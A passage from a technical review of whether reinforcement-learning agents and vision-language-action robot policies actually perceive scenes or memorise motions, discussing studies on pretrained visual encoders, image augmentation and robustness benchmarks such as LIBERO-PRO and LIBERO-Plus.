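The recommendation is overstated, even if it only concerns the order in which to run tests. Agents usually start from scratch on each task, so success with photographs shows what an algorithm and a network can learn, not what they will learn in the next task. An agent may also have a skill without using it. Even with a perfect pit detector, agent A in the pit game could still jump on the fifth step every time, because training on a single level gives it no reason to change. Even Blüml and colleagues' SCoBot agents, which receive a list of objects, did worse on altered Atari games. Researchers would still have to test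 agents by moving the pit or blanking the picture.

Failure on a recognition task can be more informative than success. If an algorithm can't learn to recognise an object even when that is nearly the whole task, a high score on a harder task with similar images deserves suspicion. The images have to be similar because the ball in Pong is much easier to find than a bicycle in a photograph.

### Naming and finding things in photographs

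In the recognition task, Zhang and colleagues covered an image and placed the agent at a random position on it. At every step, the agent moved up, down, left or right, uncovered a small window and guessed the image's class. It lost 0.1 for each wrong answer, and the episode ended when it guessed correctly or had taken 20 steps. The images came from the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes). The agents were trained on one set of images and tested on another.

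Memorising a series of moves doesn't help here, but an agent can still earn rewards without recognising anything. With ten classes, it can try each in turn, making 4.5 mistakes on average before it is right. It doesn't need a memory for this, because it can use the size of the growing uncovered area to tell which class to try next. The paper describes only the penalty, but it reports rewards close to 1, so a correct answer presumably earns 1. Trying the classes in turn would then earn 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 on average. With 100 classes and 20 steps, this strategy would earn about −1.6.

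PPO and ACKTR scored close to 1 on MNIST, too high to be the result of guessing. Scores were lower on the two CIFAR collections, and A2C did worst on all three datasets. These agents used a network with three convolutional layers. Replacing it with ResNet-18, an 18-layer design that works well for classifying photographs, didn't help. PPO did about as well as before on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but ACKTR and A2C did much worse, and no algorithm did well on CIFAR-100.

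The localisation task used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The agent starts in the centre of a picture, receives the name of a class, such as a type of vehicle, and has 200 steps to move its window onto an object of that class. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the object and nothing before that. PPO failed to learn the task, while A2C and ACKTR reached the object in at most 40% of episodes. ResNet-18 again did slightly worse than the small network.

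Some of that 40% may not involve sight. In a street scene, the road is usually at the bottom and the sky at the top, so an agent could find either from its name alone. The paper doesn't report a control agent that received the name but no picture, which would have shown how often an agent can succeed this way.

### Poor vision or a weak training signal?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that agents trained end to end, from pixels to actions, were not learning visual comprehension. Their results support this for the harder images, but don't show that the networks were incapable of learning it. Networks like ResNet-18 learn to classify photographs well when they are trained with the correct answers, whereas the agent in the recognition task finds out only whether its guess was right.

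A one-step version of the task shows how much this matters. Suppose the network gives each class c a score z_c and converts the scores into probabilities p_c in the usual way, by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Let y be the correct class. Supervised training increases log p_y. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct guess increases the expected reward, which is p_y itself. The effects of raising the correct class's score are

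∂ log p_y / ∂z_y = 1 − p_y and ∂p_y / ∂z_y = p_y (1 − p_y).

The reinforcement learning signal is smaller by a factor of p_y. If all classes are equally likely at the start, it is 10 times weaker with ten classes and 100 times weaker with 100. The agent also has to estimate it from random guesses, which adds noise. Practical algorithms rescale their updates, so training won't necessarily take 100 times as long. But the calculation shows why 100 classes are much harder to learn from rewards than from labels.

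Two other results point to the training signal. A2C was the worst algorithm at naming images but did better than PPO at finding objects, a reversal that poor vision alone wouldn't explain. When PPO trained on CIFAR-10 with windows of different sizes, the smallest eventually gave the best results, even though a larger window reveals more of the image.

Zhang and colleagues also found that rewards were higher when episodes had a shorter time limit, and suggested that more immediate rewards make learning easier. That comparison is less convincing, because a shorter limit can raise the average reward without any improvement in recognition. An agent that keeps repeating one wrong answer loses 1 point if the limit is 10 steps and 4 points if it is 40.

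Researchers could settle the question by training the same networks on the same partly uncovered images, but with labels. If the networks succeeded, the problem would be the training signal. Deep networks are probably not unsuited to reinforcement learning in general, since the deeper network did better in later results on CoinRun.

If rewards are a poor training signal for vision, it makes sense to train vision some other way before the agent learns to act. Several groups have tested versions of this idea, usually with a vision network already trained on other images.

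### Agents with maps of depth and objects

Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, measured how much agents would gain from a perfect vision system. Their agents drove a car through the city in Grand Theft Auto V, rode a dirt bike along the game's mountain trails, or fought opponents in a labyrinth in VizDoom, a research version of Doom. Some agents received only the image. Others also received maps taken from the game's internal data, which gave each pixel's distance, object type, motion and, in Grand Theft Auto, surface colour without the effect of lighting.

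With all the maps, agents succeeded about twice as often in both driving tasks and killed over 20% more enemies in VizDoom. The maps of distance and object type helped most. All the tests used parts of the city, trails or labyrinths that the agents hadn't trained in.

The game's own data may include information that isn't visible in the image. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the maps from the image. Agents that used these predictions still did significantly better than agents with the image alone. Agents with the same network structure but no correct maps to learn from needed about ten times as much driving data to match those with predicted maps, so the advantage came from the visual training and not just from a larger network.

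The researchers also added some of the test tracks to the training set. On those tracks, agents without any visual training completed 97% of city drives and 100% of trail rides, while agents with predicted maps completed 100% and 94%. The gap between the two groups appeared only in places they hadn't seen, so training scores would not have revealed it.

This is good evidence that training in vision improves generalisation, but it doesn't show that the training has to come first. It is also of little use for judging the effect of weak rewards, because the driving agents learned by imitation. The game's autopilot supplied the right steering angle for every frame, much as a label supplies the right class for a photograph.

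In *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies*, Sax, Emi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train agents in simulated copies of real buildings. The agents had to find a wooden crate, explore as much space as possible or reach given coordinates. Each agent received the output of one of 20 vision networks instead of the raw image. These networks had each already learned a single skill, such as estimating distance, detecting edges or classifying objects, and stayed frozen while the agent trained with a version of PPO.

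For comparison, some agents learned from the raw image, and "blind" agents saw the same fixed image at every step. In the crate task, agents trained in a 40-square-metre space and were tested in other buildings totalling 416 square metres. The agents that learned from raw images did well in training but rarely beat the blind ones in the test buildings. In each task, several of the vision networks led to significantly better results, even though Sax and colleagues had chosen the training settings to suit the agents that learned from scratch.

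When the researchers repeated the experiment in VizDoom, the advantage of pretrained vision depended on the training images. At first, only agents with pretrained vision could cope with new wall textures. After the researchers added random textures similar to those in the test to the training images, agents trained from scratch generalised too. Pretraining had apparently made up for a lack of visual variety in the training images.

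### Training from scratch with altered images

An agent trained from scratch is a weak baseline if it has seen only unaltered images. *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) trained one on randomly shifted images and compared it with three frozen encoders on 17 tasks. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a code. PVR had learned from ordinary photographs, and MVP and R3M from pictures and videos of people handling things.

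The table shows success rates for policies trained to imitate demonstrations. The last column gives the best result from the three encoders for each task, so it slightly favours pretraining.

| Task in Hansen and colleagues | From scratch, plain images | From scratch, shifted images | Best frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hand, pen | 22% | 75% | 81% |
| Simulated hand, moving an object | 17% | 51% | 48% |
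| Real robot, reaching | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Real robot, picking up | 25% | 55% | 35% |

The first and last columns show a large advantage for pretraining, but most of it disappears when the agent trained from scratch learns from shifted images. In tests with reinforcement learning, including eight robot tasks with PPO, training from scratch was again competitive, and no encoder was best in every test.

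Hansen and colleagues also trained agents in clean scenes and tested them with new colours and video backgrounds. On the video backgrounds, policies trained from scratch had a normalised return of 46.6 if their training images were blended with photographs and 33.0 if the images were recoloured. The best frozen encoder had a return of 9.2. The comparison isn't quite fair to the encoders, because the blended photographs resemble the test backgrounds, but it shows that pretraining on many real images doesn't by itself teach an agent to ignore a video background.

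The encoders may have done poorly because they learned from photographs and videos that look very different from simulated robots. To test this, the researchers continued training the encoders on the simulated hand tasks.

| Average success on simulated hand tasks | Frozen | Trained further, plain images | Trained further, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 64.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| PVR | 52.9% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
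| MVP | 44.0% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| From scratch | – | 19.4% | 63.1% |

R3M improved on training from scratch by 17 points, but only when its further training used shifted images. Without the shifts, further training made all three encoders worse. Pretraining can therefore help, as long as further training doesn't damage what the encoder has already learned. Hansen and colleagues expected pretraining to become more useful as benchmarks included more varied and realistic scenes.

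### Learning to see before acting or at the same time

Most of these experiments don't test the order of training, because they compare an agent that had visual training with one that had none. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing it. The study tried five ways of training an encoder, such as reconstructing images or predicting the action between two frames. In some runs, the encoder learned one of these tasks first, and the whole network then learned to imitate demonstrations. In others, the network learned both at once.

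The ten tasks included CoinRun and three other Procgen games, where agents need to cope with new levels. Visual training improved on plain imitation, but altering the images during imitation gave the same benefit on average. On the cheetah-running task, for instance, plain imitation scored 617 and imitation with altered images scored 690. When used for pretraining, the best of the five methods scored 687 and the worst scored 458. Training the policy on altered images often made much more difference than adding separate visual training.

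Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024), in *DMC-VB*, reached a similar conclusion about imitation with distractors. They built datasets of recorded behaviour from ten tasks, three in which simulated bodies walk or run and seven in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze. Each dataset contains a million steps. The locomotion recordings come in three versions: plain, with a new but fixed background, colour and camera angle, or with a video background and a moving camera. Every image is paired with the true state of the body and its surroundings, so researchers can also train a policy on that state to measure how much better it would do with perfect vision.

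Policies that received these facts did far better than policies that received images, but training an encoder first, then freezing it and training the policy, didn't close the gap. The best method overall was plain imitation, with the encoder and policy learning together from the start.

Two of the pretraining methods were at a disadvantage. One learned to predict the action between consecutive observations, and such a one-step model can give distant positions the same code, as the corridor example showed. The other used DINO, an encoder pretrained on photographs, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Ortiz and colleagues padded their 64-by-64 images to that size, so the scene took up only about 8% of the input.

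Pretraining did help when there were only a few expert demonstrations but many recordings of less skilful play. This is a more realistic case for learning in stages, because an encoder can learn what the world looks like from poor play without the policy learning to imitate it.

None of this settles the question for reinforcement learning. In imitation, the demonstrator provides the correct action at every step, so the encoder gets a strong signal even without separate visual training. A direct test would train three agents from rewards, with the same network and the same number of steps in the game. One would learn from labelled images first, another would learn from the same labels while it learned to act, and the third would get no labels. The test would have to include changes that none of the agents had seen in training, since Zhou and colleagues' driving agents would have looked equally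 good if they hadn't been tested in new places.

### Mild and severe changes

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that pretrained vision usually did not help agents that learn a world model, even though it could have freed them to concentrate on predicting what happens next. They put frozen encoders into DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 and trained the agents on ten tasks, from balancing a pole to stacking cubes and collecting objects in a maze of rooms. Agents that trained their own encoders from scratch usually learned as fast or faster, and they did better with held-out colours, sizes and objects. Even encoders pretrained on images from the tasks themselves did worse than those trained from scratch.

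The researchers looked for the reason in a pendulum task. Agents whose models predicted rewards badly tended to have low scores (r = −0.66), while errors in predicting the next latent state had no significant correlation with scores (r = −0.22). When agents learned from scratch, situations with similar rewards were close together in their latent space, but with pretrained encoders, high and low rewards were more mixed. Training on photographs doesn't teach an encoder to emphasise whatever earns a reward in a particular task, and a frozen encoder can't adapt. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and agents with one pretrained encoder predicted rewards well but did not perform well.

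The test also favoured training from scratch. Agents trained on 80% of the variations and were tested on the other 20%, so they had already learned that colour and size could change. This setup was closer to distractor training than to clean training.

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tested kinds of changes that never occurred in training. They used DreamerV3 with two pretrained encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP. They either froze each encoder, fine-tuned all of it, or fine-tuned only the last quarter of its layers. The two tasks were picking up household objects from a table with a robot arm and driving a car along a highway.

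With new objects in new positions on the same table, the agent trained from scratch still did best, as Schneider and colleagues would have predicted. But when the table also changed from light to dark wood, its score dropped by 106%, which means it did worse than random actions. The agent using DINOv2 with only the last layers retrained lost 28%. In fog, rain and darkness on the highway, the agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its score in milder conditions and 87% in severe ones. The agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%.

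The fully retrained encoders did well on the original tasks but failed with the dark table and in the worst weather. They had also become very poor at classifying ordinary photographs, so they had evidently lost much of what they had learned before. The arm tended to turn its camera away from the dark table. Jones and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use details of the light wood as cues, which would make the table's texture a spurious feature.

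These results come from two environments and three random seeds. The pretrained encoders were also larger than the network trained from scratch and received sharper images. More importantly, the agent trained from scratch was a standard DreamerV3. Hansen and colleagues had shown that agents trained from scratch can gain a lot from recoloured or blended training images, so DreamerV3 with augmentation would be a better test of whether pretraining is necessary.

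Together, the two studies suggest that pretraining helps most when the agent's training doesn't include the kind of change it will face later. This agrees with the VizDoom result, where random textures removed the advantage. It doesn't explain why frozen encoders performed so badly with video backgrounds in the experiments by Hansen and colleagues. Those experiments used different encoders and images of simple simulated bodies, and either difference could be the cause.

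Pretraining didn't speed up learning in either study. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between the learning curves, even when the encoder could adapt. Poor training signals may still limit visual learning in some tasks, but here the agent trained from scratch quickly learned a usable representation. That representation stopped working when the scene looked different.

### What an agent needs to see

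Object recognition isn't always the most useful visual skill. In the buildings that Sax and colleagues used, agents with the object-classification network were best at finding the crate, while those with the distance-estimation network were best at exploring. Neither network worked well for the other task. This makes sense, because an explorer needs to find doorways and open space, and hardly needs to identify objects. In VizDoom, too, no single network was best for both tasks. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019), also concludes that the right choice generally depends on the final task.

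Another example comes from the driving experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the car did much worse with a frozen CLIP encoder than with any other encoder, even in good weather. Further training largely fixed this. CLIP learned to match whole images with captions, which requires identifying what is in a picture but not precisely where. An encoding that is good for recognising cars may therefore not include which lane they are in, which a driver has to know.

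Across the pretrained encoders that Jones and colleagues tested, accuracy in classifying photographs correlated strongly with performance after the most severe changes, at 0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the table task. This correlation may reflect how much the encoders had forgotten, rather than a benefit from learning recognition first, because many of them differed mainly in how much further training they had received. According to the same paper, in earlier comparisons of frozen encoders, the ability to separate objects from their surroundings predicted how well a policy would generalise, but classification accuracy did not.

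A first stage of training could cover several visual skills. Sax and colleagues chose small sets from 20 vision networks so that each of the 20 was close to at least one network in the set. They judged closeness by how well one visual skill transfers to another, without considering the agent's task. Agents using a set of four did nearly as well as, or better than, agents using the best single network for each task, and they didn't take noticeably longer to learn. But all three tasks involved moving through a building, and the researchers caution that other tasks, such as handling objects, may need different kinds of vision.

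## Robot policies: memorised motions and changed scenes

The question of whether an agent perceives or memorises has come up again with robot policies that start from pretrained vision. A vision-language-action model (VLA) begins as a model that learned to connect images and text from internet data. Further training on recordings of robots turns it into a policy that takes camera images and an instruction, such as to put the salad dressing in the basket, and outputs arm movements. Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, without rewards, so their failures bear on reinforcement learning only by analogy. The exceptions are VLAs that researchers have fine-tuned with rewards.

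### Nearly identical training and test tasks

Researchers usually compare VLAs on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated table-top tasks, where many succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the benchmark's test tasks barely differ from its training tasks. The instruction, objects, surroundings and criterion for success are the same, and only the objects' starting positions change, by amounts too small to notice.

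LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes to the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested three models on it: OpenVLA, which receives one image at each step, and pi0 and pi0.5, two models from the company Physical Intelligence. OpenVLA and pi0 never succeeded when the target object was more than 0.2 units from its original position. The success rate of pi0.5 reached zero at about 0.4 units. However, pi0.5 still succeeded in 38% of episodes with changed positions in one of LIBERO's four suites, so the abstract's report of a collapse to 0.0% is too sweeping.

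The paper reports its most striking findings as demonstrations, without success rates. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the model grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on air where the dressing usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the model made nearly the same movements as before.

### Replayed motion or ignored instruction

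Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models recall action sequences and layouts instead of understanding the task. That conclusion covers both a policy that repeats a trained motion regardless of where the target is and one that sees the objects well but ignores the instruction.

| Change | Policy that repeats a trained motion | Policy that sees objects but ignores the instruction |
|---|---|---|
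| Move the target | Reaches for the old place | Reaches for the new place |
| Remove the target | Reaches for the old place | Has no reason to reach for the old place |
| Put another object in its place | Grasps the new object | May grasp the new object |
| Replace the instruction with nonsense | Does the usual task | Does the usual task |

Only moving or removing the target can distinguish a policy that replays a memorised motion from one that ignores its instructions. The measured results come from moving the target, so *LIBERO-PRO* has better evidence of replayed motion than of ignored instructions.

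*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about instructions. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, did about as well as usual on LIBERO's object suite, and its success fell sharply only on tasks with several stages. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero and the models tended to carry on with the original task. This test is more informative than one with random letters, because a request for tomato sauce has a correct response.

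A policy that repeats a trained motion is not necessarily open-loop. OpenVLA has no memory of earlier images, so to follow a memorised path it would have to judge its progress from the current image, most likely from the position of its own arm. Consistent with this, success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues turned all the camera images black, although this could also be because black images are unlike anything in training. With only the main camera black, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes.

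### Seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues tested ten models with seven kinds of change. Without changes, the models succeeded in 91% of episodes on average. The table shows how many percentage points their success rates fell, with averages calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Change in LIBERO-Plus | Average of ten models | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position and field of view | 62 | 75 | 37 | 78 |
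| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 72 | 60 | 88 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 57 | 20 | 15 |
| Extra objects or a moved target | 30 | 45 | 20 | 24 |
| Lighting | 30 | 72 | 11 | 15 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 50 | 16 | 33 |
| Background textures | 23 | 51 | 5 | 16 |

Background changes reduced performance the least on average. They had a smaller effect than both camera and starting-pose changes in nine of the ten models. The exception is WorldVLA, which lost 65 points with new backgrounds and 49 with new starting poses. The changes aren't matched in size, so a smaller camera movement or a more extreme background could change the ranking.

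A policy that follows a memorised path should tolerate a new background and fail from a new starting pose. But a policy that looks for the target might also fail from a pose it has never practised, so this pattern alone doesn't establish memorisation. Testing extra objects and moved targets separately gives clearer evidence. Adding irrelevant objects to the table made little difference to five of the models, including pi0, but moving the target reduced their success considerably. Like agent A in the pit game, these models could apparently ignore distractors without having learned to find the target wherever it was.

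### Painting out the robot

Another way to find out what a policy uses is to hide part of the image without changing the scene. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) painted over the target, the gripper, the whole robot or the background in every image the policy received. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell, averaged across LIBERO's four suites. Without masking, the success rate was 87% for pi0.5, 70% for OpenVLA and 96% for OpenVLA-OFT.

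| Hidden part and fill | pi0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, background colour | 76 | 48 | 60 |
| Target, black | 46 | 16 | 47 |
| Gripper, background colour | 53 | 52 | 3 |
| Gripper, black | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Whole robot, background colour | 56 | 69 | 18 |
| Whole robot, black | 14 | 66 | 9 |
| Background, black | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| Background, coarse mosaic | 8 | 3 | 5 |

When a black patch covered the gripper, pi0.5 lost only 7 points, but it lost 53 when the gripper was filled in with the background colour. The patch hides the gripper's appearance but still shows its position, while the background colour hides both, so pi0.5 seems to need the gripper's position more than its appearance.

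OpenVLA almost never succeeded when the whole robot was hidden, whichever of these fills the researchers used. It receives no joint readings, so the image is its only source for the arm's position. A policy that steers the gripper towards a visible target needs that position, but so does one that follows a memorised path. The result therefore shows that OpenVLA uses the robot's pixels, but not what it uses them for. OpenVLA-OFT normally also receives joint readings, which may be why its success rate fell much less.

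Hiding the target is a better test for memorised motion. The object stays on the table, so a policy that repeated its usual movement would still pick it up. With the target painted in the background colour, pi0.5 succeeded in only about 10% of episodes. Some of the failures may come from the unfamiliar patch, but such a low success rate is hard to explain if pi0.5 ignores the target and replays a motion.

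Results for individual tasks are less reassuring. In the object suite with the target hidden, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at least 94% of the time in four of the ten tasks but failed every time in another. A fourth model, X-VLA, averaged 94% in that suite with hidden targets, compared with 99% normally. The edges of the painted area may have revealed where the object was; if not, X-VLA must have learned where the objects usually stand. In the suite of longer tasks, hiding the targets cut X-VLA's success from 96% to 46%, so the same model may rely on a memorised position in some tasks and on the visible target in others.

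Shi and colleagues also blocked connections inside pi0.5 to see how it used the instruction. Preventing the part that produces actions from reading the instruction directly reduced success by only 1.3 points, but information from the text could already have mixed with the image by then. Blocking that earlier exchange reduced success from 96% to 12% in the suite that tests different goals, but only from 100% to 72% in the object suite. Instructions therefore affect what pi0.5 does, though apparently less when the scene already suggests the task. The researchers caution that failures caused by cutting connections aren't the same as failures in an unfamiliar scene.

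### Scores on LIBERO-PRO in 2026

More recent scores on LIBERO-PRO show a large drop but no general collapse. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several versions of pi0.5 on the same LIBERO demonstrations. The table shows average success over the four suites and three training runs.

| Success in Kim and colleagues (%) | Plain imitation | With prediction | With shuffled prediction |
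|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 92.3 | 94.7 | 92.2 |
| Reworded instruction | 86.0 | 88.3 | 85.0 |
| Changed object appearance | 72.3 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Moved objects | 48.8 | 60.9 | 42.8 |
| Changed surroundings | 49.5 | 58.8 | 52.7 |
| Changed task | 40.8 | 46.0 | 38.8 |
| Average of the five changes | 59.5 | 66.3 | 59.2 |

The success rate of plain imitation learning fell by nearly half when objects moved. The 38% in the original paper comes from a single suite, so the two figures don't show how much vision-language-action models (VLAs) have improved since 2025.

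In LIBERO-PRO, changing the surroundings hurt performance almost as much as moving the objects, which conflicts with the mild effect of background changes in LIBERO-Plus. The benchmarks make different changes, and LIBERO-PRO's category can include lighting as well as background. It is too early to conclude that VLAs can generally cope with new scenery. Comparable 2026 scores for LIBERO-Plus are hard to find, so it is less clear whether models still fail when the camera or starting pose changes.

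In the second column, the network also had to predict during training how the features of each small patch of the main camera's image would change by a later frame. Kim and colleagues attached each prediction directly to its patch, so that correcting errors would improve the part of the network that represents the image. In the third column, the network was trained to predict the wrong futures, and the average gain disappeared. This makes it unlikely that the benefit came just from extra training or a larger network.

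The researchers also tested five versions on a real robot, with a blurred camera image and with a pot in unfamiliar places. The version with direct predictions had the highest combined success under these changes. But the new pot positions also required a different grasp, so the pot test measures more than the ability to find a moved object.

### Demonstrators who see less

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) changed what the human demonstrators could see rather than changing the network. A person who sees a whole maze takes the shortest route to the goal, and a policy that copies such routes can do well by memorising each maze. If the person sees only a small area, they have to explore, and the same way of exploring can work in other mazes.

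The researchers tried this in two Procgen games, one with a single goal in a maze and one that also has locked doors and keys. People played 200 training levels, either with the full view or "blindfolded", with everything hidden except the area around the character. Both kinds of policy learned from the full images and had a memory, which they needed to copy the players' exploration. They did similarly well on the training levels, but on new levels the policy that copied blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the other got slightly worse.

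Blindfolded players took longer routes, so their demonstrations contained more steps. To check whether this explained the result, Zisselman and colleagues trained another maze policy on 4,600 ordinary demonstrations instead of 2,000, to match the total number of steps in the blindfolded ones. This policy still overfitted to the training levels.

They then applied the idea to a real robot that had to insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes. In one comparison, people demonstrated the task with a square and a star, and the robot also had to insert a plus and an ellipse. The demonstrators watched images from the robot's wrist cameras, in which the researchers either hid the hole's shape or added random noise.

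| Demonstrator's view | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Severe noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole's shape hidden | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Success with the new shapes rose from about 20% to nearly 100% when demonstrators couldn't see the hole's shape. Severe noise helped much less, because the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time. Success with the training shapes also rose, so some of the gain probably comes from a more reliable way of inserting pegs in general. The blindfolded demonstrations were longer here too, and the peg experiment doesn't control for length.

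The method gives the policy examples of searching, which depends less on the hole's exact shape, as with the blind assembly policies that searched by touch. It doesn't make the policy better at recognising holes. The policy still receives the clear image but has less reason to tie its movements to a particular hole.

Zisselman and colleagues support this with a mathematical bound on how far the policy falls short of the best possible one. One term grows with

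√(I / m),

where m is the number of demonstrated tasks and I is the amount of information about the particular task that the demonstrator acts on. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. Another term covers the demonstrator's own mistakes, so hiding too much can cancel the benefit. The right blindfold also differs from one task to another, and the researchers leave open how to find it.

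### Imitation and rewards under visual change

Reinforcement learning might help because a policy that learns by trial and error encounters situations that no demonstrator recorded. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested this by fine-tuning OpenVLA to pick up an object and place it in a receptacle. Some versions only imitated demonstrations, while others learned from 140 demonstrations and then trained with PPO to maximise reward.

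Training included 16 tables, 16 objects and varied positions. The researchers then tested three kinds of change separately. Visual changes included new tables, textures laid over the image and image noise. Changes of meaning included new objects and reworded instructions. Changes of execution included new starting poses and an object that moved during the episode. Reinforcement learning did substantially better than imitation on changes of execution, moderately better on changes of meaning and about as well on visual changes.

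The overall averages can hide this. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reproduces the reward training with similar results, reports success rates under unfamiliar conditions of about 75% with rewards and 55% with imitation. Under familiar conditions, the rates were 94% and 78%. The generalisation gap was therefore 19 points with rewards and 23 with imitation. Most of the advantage of reward training in unfamiliar conditions was also present in familiar ones.

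Trial and error probably brought no visual improvement because it takes the robot to new positions but doesn't show it new tables. If an irrelevant feature of the 16 training tables works as a cue, the reward doesn't discourage the policy from using it. One of the ten models in LIBERO-Plus, RIPT-VLA, had reward training. It lost 39 points to camera changes and 61 to new starting poses, close to the 37 and 60 lost by OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation. The comparison isn't controlled, but it gives no sign that rewards alone solve the problem.

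*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) also notes that VLAs can still generalise poorly to new visual conditions after reward training. It proposes guiding the policy's response to each visual change during training, so that the policy learns which changes to ignore and which to act on. This is close to the definition of perception used here.

Researchers can also add the missing variety to the training images. *World-Gymnast* fine-tunes OpenVLA-OFT by reinforcement learning inside a learned model that generates video of what the robot's actions would do. Another AI model classifies each video as a success or failure. Each practice episode needs only a starting image and an instruction, so researchers can add irrelevant objects to the image without building a new scene.

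| Training in *World-Gymnast* | Success on original tasks in the learned simulator |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 58% |
| Rewards | 74% |
| Rewards, with added distractor objects | 78% |
| Rewards, with new instructions | 81% |
| Rewards, with five more tasks | 81% |

The gain from training with distractors is small and was measured on tasks without added distractors. New instructions and extra tasks raised success at least as much, so the gain may simply come from more varied training. The paper claims greater robustness on new images with distractors, but supports this with example episodes instead of success rates.

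On a real robot, reward training without the added distractors raised success at putting an aubergine in a sink from 4% to 72%, and in a basket from 8% to 78%. A version trained for the same tasks in a conventional simulator reached 32% and 40%. The real-robot tests didn't vary the scene systematically, so these gains in skill provide little evidence about visual generalisation.

A further experiment shows that reward training can easily produce a specialist. The researchers trained the policy in the learned simulator from the starting image of the test scene. Its success at closing a drawer on the real robot rose from 62% to 100%, but it generally became worse at the other tasks.
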